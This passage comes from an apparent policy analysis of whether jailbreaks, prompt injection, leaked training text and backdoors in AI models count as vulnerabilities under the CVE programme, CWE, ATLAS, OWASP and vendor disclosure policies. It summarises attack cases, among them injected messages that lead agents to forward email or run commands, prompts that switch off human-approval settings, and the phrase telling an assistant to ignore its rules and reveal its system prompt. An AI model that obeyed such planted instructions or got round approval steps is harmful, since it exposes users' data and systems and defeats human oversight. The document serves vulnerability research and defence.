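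Jailbreaks had a slightly better chance of getting a CVE number under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024). Those rules also discouraged numbers for detection bypasses, but made an exception where a product "explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails to do so". That exception might have covered a jailbreak if the developer had advertised that its model recognises and refuses requests for malware. In 2026 the board replaced the exception with two others, one for techniques that are "fundamentally ineffective" and one for specific vulnerabilities in how a technique is implemented. The board described the change as a clarification, and nothing in the revision history suggests that it was thinking of chatbots. A researcher who wants a number for a jailbreak now has to show that refusal training is fundamentally ineffective, or find a specific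 mistake in how the developer built the safeguard.

The obstacles for the leaked training text are more practical, at least when the passage came from private correspondence rather than a public web page. The lack of a fix doesn't matter. The product would be the model, although the CNA would have to decide whether weights count as "vulnerable code", the phrase used to determine whether several products share a CVE number. It would also have to say which versions are affected, which is difficult if the developer updates the model every few days.

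A separate rule for backdoors allows but does not require CNAs to treat a product that someone has modified to become malicious as a vulnerability. A model with a hidden trigger planted in its weights fits that description well.

A CNA that still can't decide after a reasonable effort should "err on the side of assignment", so that people can at least identify and discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue. This supports giving the leaked text a CVE number. It is weaker support for giving the jailbreak one, because the rule about imperfect techniques gives most CNAs a clear enough reason to refuse.

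### The programme's unfinished guidance on AI

The board that approves these rules has been trying to say something more definite about AI since 2023. That July, while it was revising the rules, someone asked whether the next update could cover AI. The answer was no, because the board needed "more time to get AI/ML right", according to the notes of the CVE Program (2023).

In spring 2024 the board held an AI workshop after VulnCon, a conference on vulnerability management. Participants sorted examples of AI "vulnerabilities" using the draft of the new rules. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024), they found no reason CNAs could not assign numbers to vulnerabilities in large language models. This finding meant that a model can have a vulnerability, but not that a jailbreak or a leaked letter is one.

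The programme then published a blog post about AI, intended as the first of a series on what was in and out of scope. The second post was not ready by August 2024. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024) for that month list four topics before a new AI working group. Ordinary vulnerabilities in AI tools were straightforward. The group was less sure whether poor output could be a vulnerability, and whether it mattered that an organisation had applied a model trained on medical conditions to business. It also wondered how to record versions of services that change daily or faster.

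The four topics don't mention prompt injection or jailbreaks by name. Two of them concern models that give bad answers with no attacker involved, so the group was apparently still working out how to separate security problems from quality problems. The mood was more relaxed at a workshop for CNAs in October 2024, where the CVE Program (2024) summed up the new technology-neutral rules in its notes as "Open season on cloud! And AI! Anything!" By December, a board member was worried that outside organisations would shape the scope of AI records if the programme didn't (CVE Program, 2024).

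In January 2025 the working group reported on a survey asking its members for their views and for specific cases in which they would assign a CVE number. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025) describe the results as "surprisingly mixed" and give no figures. Microsoft's Copilot drafted the notes and the programme then reviewed and edited them, so it is unclear whose judgement "surprisingly" reflects. The members had volunteered to work on the problem and the new rules were already in force, but they still disagreed. The group was also still defining basic terms such as "model" and "system".

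By October 2025 the group had drafted a playbook to clarify, for organisations that release products with AI in them, when flaws in AI systems should receive CVE numbers. The draft concentrated on prompt injection and on deserialization bugs in models (flaws in how software unpacks a saved file, like the one in the assistant's loading code). According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025), the group traced "most issues" to the applications built on AI models rather than to the models themselves. The board discussed whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, and whether it needed to distinguish vulnerabilities more precisely from weaknesses and exploits.

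No public version appears to have followed. The 2026 rules list other documents that CNAs may need to consult, none of which is guidance on AI. The programme has since been busy with AI companies that find bugs in other people's software, and held a forum on the subject in July (CVE Program, 2026).

The minutes are therefore the best public evidence of what the playbook contains, but they support only a modest conclusion. "Most issues" describes frequency and allows for some issues in the models themselves. It may also partly reflect who requests CVE numbers. A researcher who finds a bug in a loading library knows that the CVE catalogue covers such bugs, whereas someone who has extracted a stranger's letter from a model may not think to request a number.

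### NVIDIA's case against numbers for models

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the fullest public argument for keeping models out of the catalogue. NVIDIA has competing interests in the outcome, since it supplies both AI models and the software that loads and runs them. Fewer records for models would spare it some embarrassment, but under its approach many of the remaining records would be assigned to the kind of software it also sells.

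NVIDIA sorts most proposed CVE records for models into three groups. Some describe bugs in the application or in the framework, the general-purpose software that runs the model. Others describe tampering with the supply chain, such as altered weights or poisoned training data. The rest describe statistical behaviour common to models, such as memorising data or misreading carefully altered inputs. In NVIDIA's view, only the bugs in applications and frameworks clearly belong in the CVE catalogue.

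NVIDIA proposes two questions for anyone considering a CVE record for a model. The first is whether the model has failed at inference (turning an input into an output) in a way that violates a security property. The second is whether the issue is specific enough to this model that a CVE number would help users identify and remedy it. NVIDIA argues that the answer to both is no in almost all cases.

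NVIDIA compares a model to a database. In blind SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a website's search box, for example, and extracts private data one bit at a time. The database answers each query correctly. The fault lies with the website, whose programmers passed the attacker's text to the database without cleaning it. Similarly, according to NVIDIA, a model that leaks information or misbehaves is performing inference as designed, and the surrounding application has failed to control who can query it or to detect malicious queries.

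NVIDIA allows one exception, for models whose training data someone deliberately poisoned to plant a backdoor. The weights of such a model are a distinct object that people can track, so a CVE number may be worthwhile. Even then, NVIDIA thinks that checking where data and weights come from will often work better.

The argument is partly persuasive for the injected email, because the email company can correct its own application. But website programmers have a dependable defence against SQL injection: they send the command and the stranger's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. Language models have no equally dependable way to separate the two, so the email company can limit what a hijacked assistant can do but can't prevent the hijacking as reliably.

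The comparison works less well for leaked training text. A website's owner knows what is in the database and can decide who may see it, but the email company licensed its model and has no list of the letters the model memorised, so it doesn't know what to screen for. NVIDIA recommends differential privacy as one of the mitigations and wants it applied at the system level. Differential privacy usually means adding measured noise during training so that no single document leaves much of a trace, which only the developer can do. If the best protection has to be added during training, it is odd to insist that the flaw lies in the application.

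The phrase "as designed" has a more general problem. In one of NVIDIA's examples, a model reads a stop sign as a speed limit because of changes too small to notice. Most people would say the model had failed. NVIDIA answers that "the model applies its parameters as trained", which is true, but by that standard no model could ever fail. A backdoored model also applies its parameters as trained, so NVIDIA's own exception can't rest on its first question unless the test is what the developer intended the model to do. By that test, a model that reveals private letters doesn't work as intended if its developer meant to keep them private.

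The CVE rules contain no general exemption for products that work as designed. CNAs should count insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, even though someone chose them. They may also count cryptographic algorithms that have become insecure because computers got faster, even though those algorithms still work as specified. The test is whether an attacker can use the product's behaviour to cause a security impact.

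NVIDIA's second question has more force. "Language models can memorise their training data" describes a type of weakness, which belongs in the CWE catalogue, and repeating it in a separate CVE record for every model would waste effort. But a common weakness can still do harm, and the CVE rules provide for shared flaws. If a vulnerability comes from functionality that nobody can use securely, a CNA must assign it one CVE number. A common type of weakness can also include flaws specific to one version of a model. If one version recites a particular person's letter, a rival's model will not necessarily do the same, because it may never have been trained on that letter.

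A CVE number can be useful even if it doesn't lead to a patch. The CVE rules recommend assigning one if a vulnerability requires "action or risk assessment" by parties other than the supplier, and a hospital choosing between two models may well want to know that one of them outputs patient records. The rules' definition of a vulnerability does not mention fixability, although NVIDIA describes the purpose of CVE numbers as tracking "discrete, fixable weaknesses".

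NVIDIA's argument is strongest for jailbreaks. Users can find almost endless new wordings, and giving each one a CVE number would overwhelm the people who have to read the catalogue. The rules would prevent that by grouping flaws that can't be fixed separately, but the result might be a single permanent record that users can jailbreak a certain model. Customers would learn almost nothing from it. That is a good reason not to create the record, but it doesn't show that jailbreaks aren't vulnerabilities.

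### Arguments for a wider catalogue, or a different one

Jonathan Spring and colleagues at CERT/CC had already considered the opposite policy in *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2020), a thought experiment about what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE numbers. They followed the consequences for both learning algorithms and individual trained models through each stage of handling a vulnerability, from discovery to response. Academic researchers knew a great deal about these flaws but had no clear way of reaching the people who deployed and maintained the systems. Spring and colleagues thought CVE numbers could help connect the two groups.

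NVIDIA wants each CVE record to lead to a repair, while Spring and colleagues valued CVE numbers as shared names that let people who would otherwise not meet talk about the same problem. Their view is closer to the CVE Program's stated purpose and fits better with the instruction to assign numbers in doubtful cases. But their argument is a thought experiment, which can't show how many records would follow or whether anyone would use them. The CERT/CC staff also wrote it before chatbots had hundreds of millions of users probing them for weaknesses.

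Andrew Grotto and James Dempsey of Stanford reached a similar position from a policy perspective in *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems* (2021). They were concerned that too many organisations were adopting machine learning without realising that attackers could deceive or manipulate it. They wanted governments to address AI explicitly in their cybersecurity policies, including those on disclosure. The exact boundary of the CVE catalogue was secondary for their purposes, because a government can set up a channel for reports about AI and leave the catalogue's staff to decide later which flaws get CVE numbers. Norm 13(j) would most naturally work the same way.

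*Bridging Cybersecurity and AI*, by the security company Palo Alto Networks, likewise argues that existing programmes need to expand to cover the listing, disclosure and later management of security risks to AI systems, such as poisoned training data and attacks that recover sensitive data from a model's outputs. NVIDIA would leave most of these risks to other mechanisms. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in wider coverage, the opposite of a model supplier's interest.

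In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), Sven Cattell, Avijit Ghosh and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee made a more radical proposal: a separate system for reporting "flaws", which they measure against a model's stated intent and scope. A developer would publish an extended model card, which would describe what the model is for and how it should behave. A researcher could report any departure from that description as a flaw, even if it had nothing to do with security. An independent panel would settle disagreements.

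Under this approach, if the card states that the model refuses to write fraudulent messages and a user jailbreaks it into writing one, the model has a flaw, and nobody has to decide whether the refusal was a security policy. The approach also answers the CVE working group's puzzle about the medical model in a business setting. If the card limits the model to medicine, the business has used it outside the stated scope, and the bad results are not the developer's flaw.

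The developer writes the standard, so a company that describes its model's behaviour in detail will seem to have more flaws than one that promises little. The panel and a procedure for widening the scope as new problems emerge are meant to guard against this, but both need developers to take part.

"Flaw" is also much too broad a reading of "vulnerabilities" in norm 13(j). A model that gives worse answers in Welsh than in English could be flawed under its model card, but it poses no threat to ICTs. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee acknowledge this breadth in their paper's subtitle, *Beyond Security Vulnerabilities*. Their proposal is better evidence that AI needs a second kind of reporting than that the UN experts' word "vulnerabilities" already covers such flaws.

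### A catalogue's rules and a diplomatic text

A government could try to use the CVE definition to interpret norm 13(j), since the 2021 UN guidance refers to "relevant international technical standards". But the CVE rules fit that description less well than ISO/IEC 29147 does, because they are the operating rules of a voluntary programme. In October 2025, most affiliations on its board's attendance list were companies, such as Microsoft, Cisco and Panasonic, and the only government bodies were CISA and NIST. Diplomats did not negotiate the rules, and the board can amend them. The board reworded a rule about imperfect detection in August 2026, and it would be strange if that had narrowed states' commitment to encourage reports about jailbreaks.

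The catalogue also excludes some vulnerabilities for reasons unrelated to the norm. CNAs should not assign numbers to vulnerabilities in products that were never publicly available. If an electricity company built its own control software and never released it, a vulnerability in that software would get no number, even though it would threaten the kind of infrastructure that the UN experts wanted to protect. A CNA's refusal to assign a number is therefore poor evidence that a flaw falls outside the norm.

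The rules are more useful against a government that denies that any AI flaw can be a vulnerability. It could not claim that security professionals reserve the word "vulnerability" for conventional software, because the rules of the main vulnerability catalogue have forbidden that distinction since 2024. A CVE record for a particular kind of flaw is some evidence that it is a vulnerability, but weaker evidence than it may appear. CNAs are supposed to assign a number when they are unsure whether to, so a record may mean only that a CNA was unsure.

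## Weakness taxonomies and the AI flaws on record

In published records, CNAs have accepted many cases of prompt injection, nearly always as a flaw in an application and not in the model it runs. Some records do describe weaknesses in models themselves, but they fit the CVE system awkwardly. No record obviously matches a jailbreak that only produces a fraudulent letter, although one CNA assigned a CVE number to something very similar in November 2026.

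### Weaknesses, attacks and risks

CWE, the catalogue of types of mistake, lists prompt injection as CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting" (LLM means large language model). Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted the entry in June 2024, and MITRE, which maintains the catalogue, published it that November. Under MITRE's *CWE-1427*, a product has this weakness if it builds prompts from outside data in a way that stops the model from distinguishing users' input from the developer's instructions.

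MITRE attributes the weakness mainly to the application, which assembles the prompt. But it also lists training among the stages where the weakness can arise, and concedes that there is "often no way for the model" to identify malicious language.

MITRE classes CWE-1427 as a kind of command injection, an older mistake closely related to SQL injection. An attacker might type a semicolon and a command after the text a website asks for, and get the website to run the command. The programmer can prevent this by neutralising the semicolon, so that the computer treats it as ordinary text.

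MITRE's example for language models is a small program that asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two CWE entries. The user is supposed to type two entry numbers, but an attacker adds an instruction to write a pirate-style poem about parrots. A few lines of code can fix this by rejecting anything that isn't an entry number. The email assistant can't use that fix because it has to accept ordinary prose, and an instruction needs no special characters. MITRE still rates the effectiveness of cleaning the input as high, which seems optimistic for such a product.

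MITRE warns people who classify vulnerabilities that CWE-1427 may be the wrong entry for a jailbreak, because the root cause "might be a different weakness". It gives the same warning about prompts that include untrusted third-party text, as in indirect prompt injection. Read strictly, this advice means that both the jailbreak and the injected email could belong under another entry, but MITRE doesn't specify which.

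CNAs often cite CWE-1427 for indirect injection anyway. The warning makes more sense for jailbreaks. Even if an application assembles its prompt correctly, a user may still get the model to answer a request it should refuse, because the fault is in how the developer trained it to refuse. MITRE is advising people on how to classify a jailbreak, which leaves open whether a jailbreak is a security weakness.

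MITRE's list of consequences gives a little support to the view that flaws in AI models are vulnerabilities. The list includes output the model's designer would not have wanted, "such as using racial slurs", alongside attackers running their own code. MITRE marks this item as affecting confidentiality, integrity and availability, but doesn't explain which of the three a slur would breach.

Two other entries cover related mistakes. CWE-1426 is for applications that don't properly check a model's output, and CWE-1039 is for recognition systems that mishandle slightly altered inputs. Cisco, which helps lead the CWE working group on AI, reported that the catalogue's July 2024 release introduced CWE-1426 and updated CWE-1039 as an AI weakness. Spring and colleagues had earlier argued that the known ways machine learning fails are best understood as candidates for CWE entries. MITRE has thus accepted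 at least one weakness, CWE-1039, that lies largely in the model. But a CWE entry doesn't show that any particular model has a vulnerability.

NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning classifies attacks rather than mistakes. According to *Securing AI Systems* (2025), which proposes a simpler scheme, the 2025 edition first separates predictive AI systems from generative ones, then groups attacks by the attacker's objective: damaging availability, integrity or privacy, misusing the system, or attacking its supply chain. A jailbreak fits best under misuse, because the user wants the model to do something the developer has forbidden. Extracting someone's letters from the training data is an attack on privacy.

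NIST has a category for jailbreaks, but under its strict view of CVE records, a jailbreak may not exploit anything that belongs in the CVE catalogue.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020; new release July 2026) catalogues attackers' techniques. It has separate entries for prompt injection and jailbreaks. The two overlap, because a user can inject a prompt directly to get harmful content. Under MITRE's definition, a jailbreak gets past a model's safety behaviour or guardrails to obtain "outputs the model is intended to withhold". This includes altering the weights of a published model, as people do to make the "uncensored" versions they share.

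MITRE notes that attackers may also jailbreak a model to extract data or operate the tools connected to it. The jailbreak is then one step in an attack on a computer system, the kind of threat norm 13(j) aims to limit. But a technique's inclusion in ATLAS is weak evidence that it exploits a vulnerability, because ATLAS also lists techniques that don't require a flaw in any product, such as phishing and reading research papers to learn about a target's technology.

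The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, ranks the ten main risks for applications built on language models. Prompt injection comes first, and the 2025 edition treats jailbreaking as a form of it. OWASP covers risks, which need not involve a flaw, so this classification does not establish that jailbreaks are close to the flaws that CNAs already accept. For example, the security company ReversingLabs notes that OWASP's material includes guidance on responding to deepfakes, and a company can be the victim of a deepfake without using AI.

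### Two early cases about models

In March 2020, security professionals published two flaws that were mainly in a model's own behaviour. The table lists them alongside three later cases about applications.

| Case | Product | Security property affected | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2019-20634, copied email classifier | Proofpoint Email Protection, in the description only | Confidentiality (low) | Settings that hide the model's scores |
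| VU#425163, classifiers trained by gradient descent | None | Not rated, but integrity is the closest | No practical solution known |
| CVE-2025-32711, "EchoLeak" | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Confidentiality | Microsoft changed its service |
| CVE-2026-136267 | Amazon Kiro Web | All three (high) | Amazon changed its service |
| CVE-2026-126767 | OpsTree REMS | Confidentiality (low) | None listed |

Proofpoint sells a filter that scores incoming email and records the scores in the message's header, a block of technical data that most people never see. Some organisations' mail servers returned messages addressed to people who didn't exist, with the scores still attached. An attacker could collect enough of these scores to train a copy of Proofpoint's model. He could then reword a malicious email until the copy scored it favourably, and send it to real people.

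MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634* lists the supplier, product and version as "n/a" and names Proofpoint in the free-text description. The severity score is 3.7 out of 10, based on a low impact on confidentiality and none on integrity or availability. That basis seems narrow, since the attacker's goal was to get malicious email past the filter. NIST classified the flaw as CWE-697, "Incorrect Comparison", in NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. People looking for AI flaws would be unlikely to search under that label.

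Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) accepted that every version of the product was affected but disputed how much the flaw mattered. The copied score was an interim one that the product did not use directly to block spam. Proofpoint also updated its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers had a newer engine that adapted to each recipient. The company advised customers to reject mail for unknown recipients before it could bounce, and suggested they could also remove the scores from the headers.

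These steps cut off the attacker's supply of scores without changing the model. Proofpoint rated the remedy as temporary in its severity assessment. Both sides of the argument about where AI flaws lie can therefore cite this case. The CVE Program accepted a flaw that mattered only for what it let an attacker learn about a model, but the product was an email filter, and the customer could address the problem by changing the filter's settings.

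CERT/CC went further in note VU#425163, which it had published 11 days before the Proofpoint record. The note concerns neural networks trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights step by step to reduce its errors. CERT/CC called the problem "a vulnerability in the algorithm" and stated it mathematically. If a trained network *f* gives an input *x* the label *y*, an attacker can choose a different label, *y*′, and find an input *x*′ that the network gives that label, even though *x*′ differs from *x* by less than some small amount ε.

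In 2019, researchers placed stickers on a closed road course to make a Tesla on Autopilot change lanes. Others used specially designed glasses frames to fool facial recognition. CERT/CC estimated that such attacks took between seconds and weeks of ordinary computing time.

CERT/CC notified no vendors, because the note did not describe a flaw in any specific product. It knew of no practical solution, but it recommended adversarial training, in which the developer adds altered inputs to the training data, and ordinary layers of protection around the model. Adversarial training makes attacks considerably harder but does not guarantee that the model is safe. CERT/CC also warned that some other proposed defences, such as hiding the information that attackers use to search for altered inputs, fail if the attacker knows about them.

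The note is probably the best precedent for including model-level weaknesses in norm 13(j). An experienced coordinator used the word "vulnerability" for a flaw with no named product and no fix, and told the public how to reduce the risk. The second half of the norm asks governments to do something similar, at least if mitigations count as remedies. The note is a less useful precedent for the reporting half, because no single company could receive the report and deal with it. It also would not meet the current CVE rule that a record must name a product.

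### Recent cases about applications

EchoLeak, which became public in 2025, closely resembles the injected email. *The AI Factor*, a report by the security company Black Kite, describes it as a critical flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, with a severity score of 9.3. An attacker could steal private data by planting text in material that the assistant used, without the victim clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

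Several public trackers list the CVE records that cite CWE-1427. CIRCL (Luxembourg's computer incident response centre), GCVE and vuln.today each do so on a page titled *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*.

One flaw on vuln.today's list is almost identical to the imaginary email assistant's. OpenHuman runs AI agents in the background on a user's Gmail, Slack and Notion accounts. A stranger could send a message containing instructions, and an agent might then forward the user's email without asking. The developers had built an approval step, but the program treated anything the agents did outside a chat as already approved. They fixed this in a new version.

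CVE-2026-136267, which Amazon published on 25 November 2026, is harder to attribute to the application alone. Kiro Web is a coding tool whose agents work in an environment on Amazon's servers. An attacker could prepare text that an agent would repeat to the user. Kiro Web did not properly separate data from markup in that text, so the attacker could run commands in the user's environment.

According to the record on CIRCL, the flaw occurred with specific models, including DeepSeek v3.2, GLM-5, two versions of MiniMax M2 and Qwen3-coder-next. Amazon did not explain why the model mattered. Perhaps some models repeat the attacker's text exactly, while others alter it enough to break the attack.

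Amazon listed only Kiro Web as the affected product and gave the affected versions as a date range, 18 May to 30 October 2026. Using dates is a workable answer to the CVE working group's question about services that change constantly.

NVIDIA's approach would attribute the flaw to Kiro Web, because a well-designed application would have handled the text safely whatever the model produced. That seems right as far as Amazon's repair goes. But a customer's choice of model also affected the risk, and the same models may behave the same way in other companies' coding tools. Amazon told Kiro Web's customers they did not need to do anything. The people who most need the information may be those who use the same models elsewhere, and a record filed under Kiro Web is a poor way to reach them.

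CVE-2026-126767 is a flaw in REMS, a monitoring product by OpsTree with a chat assistant. A logged-in user could tell the assistant to ignore its rules and reveal its system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions. Those instructions could help someone design further attacks. VulnCheck, a security company and CNA, published the record on 11 November 2026 and rated the flaw medium severity, with a low impact on confidentiality. It listed all versions up to 1.0.0 as affected and did not name a fixed one.

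This is very close to a jailbreak. The attacker is the user, nobody has broken into the server, and wording alone makes the model produce something it should have withheld. The email assistant's user gets a fraudulent letter, whereas the REMS user got text that belonged to the developer, so VulnCheck could count the result as a breach of confidentiality. If two users tried the same trick on one assistant, a CNA might see a vulnerability in one case but not the other, depending on what each user asked for.

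The REMS record should not be given too much weight. MITRE warns developers to keep secrets out of system prompts, because a model may return any information it receives. A developer who followed this advice would lose little if users read the prompt, and it would be odd to call that a breach of confidentiality. CNAs are also supposed to assign a CVE number in doubtful cases. Still, VulnCheck's view has other support, since MITRE's examples of CWE-1427 include an email analysis product that an attacker could force to reveal its system prompts.

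Other records show how much the severity of a prompt injection depends on the application. In Vikunja, a task manager, a project member could hide instructions in a task's description for a colleague's coding agent to follow. VulnCheck scored this flaw at 2.1 out of 10, partly because the attacker needed existing permission to edit the project. It scored a flaw in Vibe-Trading at 8.7. There, an attacker could plant instructions on a web page, and the application ran whatever commands the model produced, with full control of the system and no approval step. Both attacks exploit a model's tendency to follow instructions in its input, but a CNA could not have scored that weakness sensibly without knowing what the application allowed the model to do.

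Repairs to an application can be incomplete too. Amazon published three records in 2026 for Strands Agents Tools, a set of tools that developers give to AI agents. In the first, a crafted prompt could change a setting that made a tool ask a human before running commands. Amazon released a fix, and vuln.today dates the record to 3 August. Three weeks later, according to GCVE, Amazon disclosed that a prompt could bypass human consent in another tool by passing the same kind of setting through a third tool. In October, Amazon fixed a flaw that let a prompt make a tool stop hiding passwords and keys.

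In all three cases, Amazon had given the model control of a safeguard against its own mistakes. Programmers can correct that with ordinary code, and each record lists a version to install. These fixes reasonably count as remedies for the flaws in the tools, but they probably leave the models just as likely to follow an attacker's instructions.

### What the number of records can show

GCVE listed 19 records citing CWE-1427 in mid-October 2026, and CIRCL listed 32 by early December, so the number has risen quickly. But vuln.today counted only 17 in November, which suggests that the trackers collect or sort records differently. One of the earlier records on CIRCL's list concerned a prompt injection that could reveal the contents of a private issue on GitLab's software development platform. GitLab's customers learned of it in February 2025.

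None of the ten records with the highest CVE numbers on CIRCL's list has a model as its affected product. One is for DeepSeek-Reasonix, a separate program by a developer called esengine, and the flaw is in the program's source code. Because its name sounds like that of a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, anyone who counted flaws in models by searching for well-known names would probably include it by mistake.

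Two of the ten records have nothing to do with language models. IBM's record of 3 December describes an "unqualified library call" in IBM i, an operating system. In this type of flaw, a program requests a library of code without specifying where to find it, so a logged-in user can supply their own code and run it with an administrator's privileges. Johnson Controls cited CWE-1427 for a similar problem in an installer, and described it as a vulnerability in "input used for LLM prompting".

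Both companies probably meant CWE-427, the entry for unsafe search paths, and added a 1 by accident. Ten records are too few to estimate how many of the 32 are wrong, but two mistakes among them make the total unreliable. Six of the other eight records list a fix, and the two that don't are for REMS and an AI agent called LangAlpha.

The total also omits many genuine cases. MITRE published CWE-1427 only in November 2024, so earlier records can't cite it unless someone has updated them. CNAs can also choose other entries. Amazon's Kiro Web record cites both CWE-1427 and the entry for operating-system command injection. If Amazon had cited only the command injection entry, the flaw would not have been counted. According to Cisco, MITRE has added AI examples to its entries on SQL injection and code injection, so CNAs could reasonably choose those too.

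A better method is to read each record's description. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (2025), Marcello Maugeri did this automatically for about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. He built a system in which one AI agent proposed a classification and another criticised it. The system sorted records into "Non-AI", "AI Supply Chain" (conventional vulnerabilities in the software behind AI products) and "Adversarial AI" (attacks that target AI itself). It then matched the adversarial cases to NIST's 2025 taxonomy.

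The system classified about 1.57% of the records (roughly 2,000) as relevant to AI. About 1.05% of all records (roughly 1,340) fell into the supply-chain category, which would include the bug in the email assistant's loading code. Only about 0.52% (roughly 670) involved adversarial AI, and disclosure of these increased from 2024. Maugeri found that some categories in NIST's taxonomy were underrepresented, and recommended that future studies use full security advisories as well as the short CVE descriptions.

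These figures fit the CVE working group's impression that most AI flaws are in the software around the model. But Maugeri's abstract gives no error rate, which matters because the categories are so small. Wrongly putting 0.5% of the ordinary records in the adversarial category would have added about 630 false cases, nearly as many as the system found in total. The system could also have missed real cases. The ratio of two supply-chain flaws to each adversarial one is therefore a rough guide at best.

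*Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, by the security company Trend Micro, gives a much higher count of 2,130 AI-related CVEs in 2025, or 4.42% of that year's records. Maugeri's figure may be lower partly because it covers several years, including some before AI assistants became common. The count also depends on what qualifies as an AI vulnerability. Black Kite's list of notable AI flaws in 2025 includes one in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, that let an attacker bypass a control on connections from a web browser. Similar mistakes occur in products that contain no AI.

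The higher count mostly shows that AI companies have many conventional vulnerabilities, and nobody disputes that norm 13(j) covers those. Maugeri's adversarial category is closer to the disputed flaws, but it counts only published records, so it leaves out AI flaws that people found and never reported, or reported without getting a CVE number.

There is good reason to think such flaws are common. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), a report on an expert workshop, describes strong incentives against disclosure. Several participants thought AI vulnerabilities attracted more attention than many ordinary ones. A company might therefore prefer not to look for them, especially without established norms for handling what it found. Participants also discussed whether coordinated disclosure could work for flaws that nobody can patch.

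Flaws that don't fit the CVE catalogue have not been recorded in large numbers in another one. The AI Vulnerability Database, an open-source project, accepts reports from contributors and gives each vulnerability a number. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the database's website had 40 public vulnerability entries, 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023. The database concentrates on flaws from the development of AI systems and does not yet cover their deployment, so it would be a poor fit for something like the injected email.

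Ordinary jailbreaks appear to have few CVE records. This could be because CNAs reject them or because few people ask for a CVE number. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot is more likely to tell the company that runs it, and some companies accept such reports without assigning CVE numbers.

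## What AI vendors accept as a vulnerability report

Most of the AI companies that have taken a public position on jailbreaks exclude them from their security reporting programmes, though several accept them through another channel. They are more willing to accept reports of prompt injection, especially when it harms someone other than the person typing. Norm 13(j) depends heavily on these choices, because a government can encourage a researcher to report a flaw, but the vendor decides whether to act on the report.

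### A survey of 264 vendors

The broadest evidence comes from *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), which studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. The sample comes from nine product lists by the research firm Gartner, including model providers, coding assistants and data science platforms, with each company counted once. The researchers looked for policies in websites' security contact files, on platforms that host bug bounties (programmes that pay for reports), through search engines and on the companies' own sites.

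Ninety-six of the 264 vendors (36%) had no public channel for security reports, not even an email address. Only 48 (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities. That count may be slightly low, because Piao and colleagues later describe 46 vendors that explain how to report AI flaws and seven that refuse such reports, for a total of 53. Among model providers, 48% mentioned AI vulnerabilities and only 8% had no channel, compared with 68% of data science platforms that had no channel.

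Piao and colleagues divided what the 48 vendors had written about AI into 422 passages and labelled each by topic. Two of them separately labelled a sample of 100 and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The team found 140 places where a vendor described a type of AI flaw as in or out of scope. The table shows eight of the 18 types.

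| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Data leakage | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

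The percentages leave out every vendor that took no position. The 71% for prompt injection is 10 of 14 vendors, and the 27% for jailbreaks is 3 of 11. Of all 264 vendors, about 4% explicitly accepted prompt injection and about 1% jailbreaks. If one more vendor had accepted jailbreaks instead of excluding them, the 27% would have been 36%. Most vendors haven't mentioned jailbreaks, so the 27% doesn't show that most vendors reject them.

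Eight vendors excluded AI flaws because they wanted a demonstrable security impact, seven because they regarded the behaviour as expected, five because they wanted flaws they could reproduce and four because they considered the risk low. Only two objected that they couldn't patch the flaw. These reasons cover hallucinations and other bad output as well as jailbreaks, but they suggest that vendors worry less about the lack of a remedy than the debate over norm 13(j) implies. The most common reason resembles the CVE Program's requirement that a flaw have a security impact.

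A study of written policies can't show how vendors handle the reports they receive. The coding tool company Cursor didn't mention AI in its policy, yet it patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run commands on a user's computer. Another 49 vendors with no AI policy of their own used bounty platforms whose forms let researchers select an AI vulnerability, but selecting that option didn't guarantee that the vendor would accept the report.

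Vendors rarely publish figures on how they handle reports. According to Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, the company received more than 140 reports about its generative AI products, and roughly one in six led a product team to make a change. That rate was similar to the one across Google's wider bounty programme. However, the AI figure covers all kinds of bugs in those products, so it shows little about prompt injection in particular.

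### What OpenAI's numbering rule does to hosted models

OpenAI is a CNA, so it can assign CVE numbers to flaws in its own products. Its policy for doing so, published in November 2025 (OpenAI, 2025), covers flaws that outsiders find and that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of OpenAI's systems, its data or the software it distributes.

OpenAI excludes "AI model safety vulnerabilities", including jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses, from its vulnerability policy and asks people to report them through other channels. The exclusion is weak evidence that OpenAI doesn't consider these flaws vulnerabilities. OpenAI uses that word for them, and it probably excludes them because of how it divides work between its safety and security teams.

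Even for flaws that everyone agrees are vulnerabilities, OpenAI generally assigns identifying numbers to those in software it distributes, such as a program customers install, but generally not to "server-side issues". Almost any flaw in a hosted model is server-side, because the model runs on the developer's servers.

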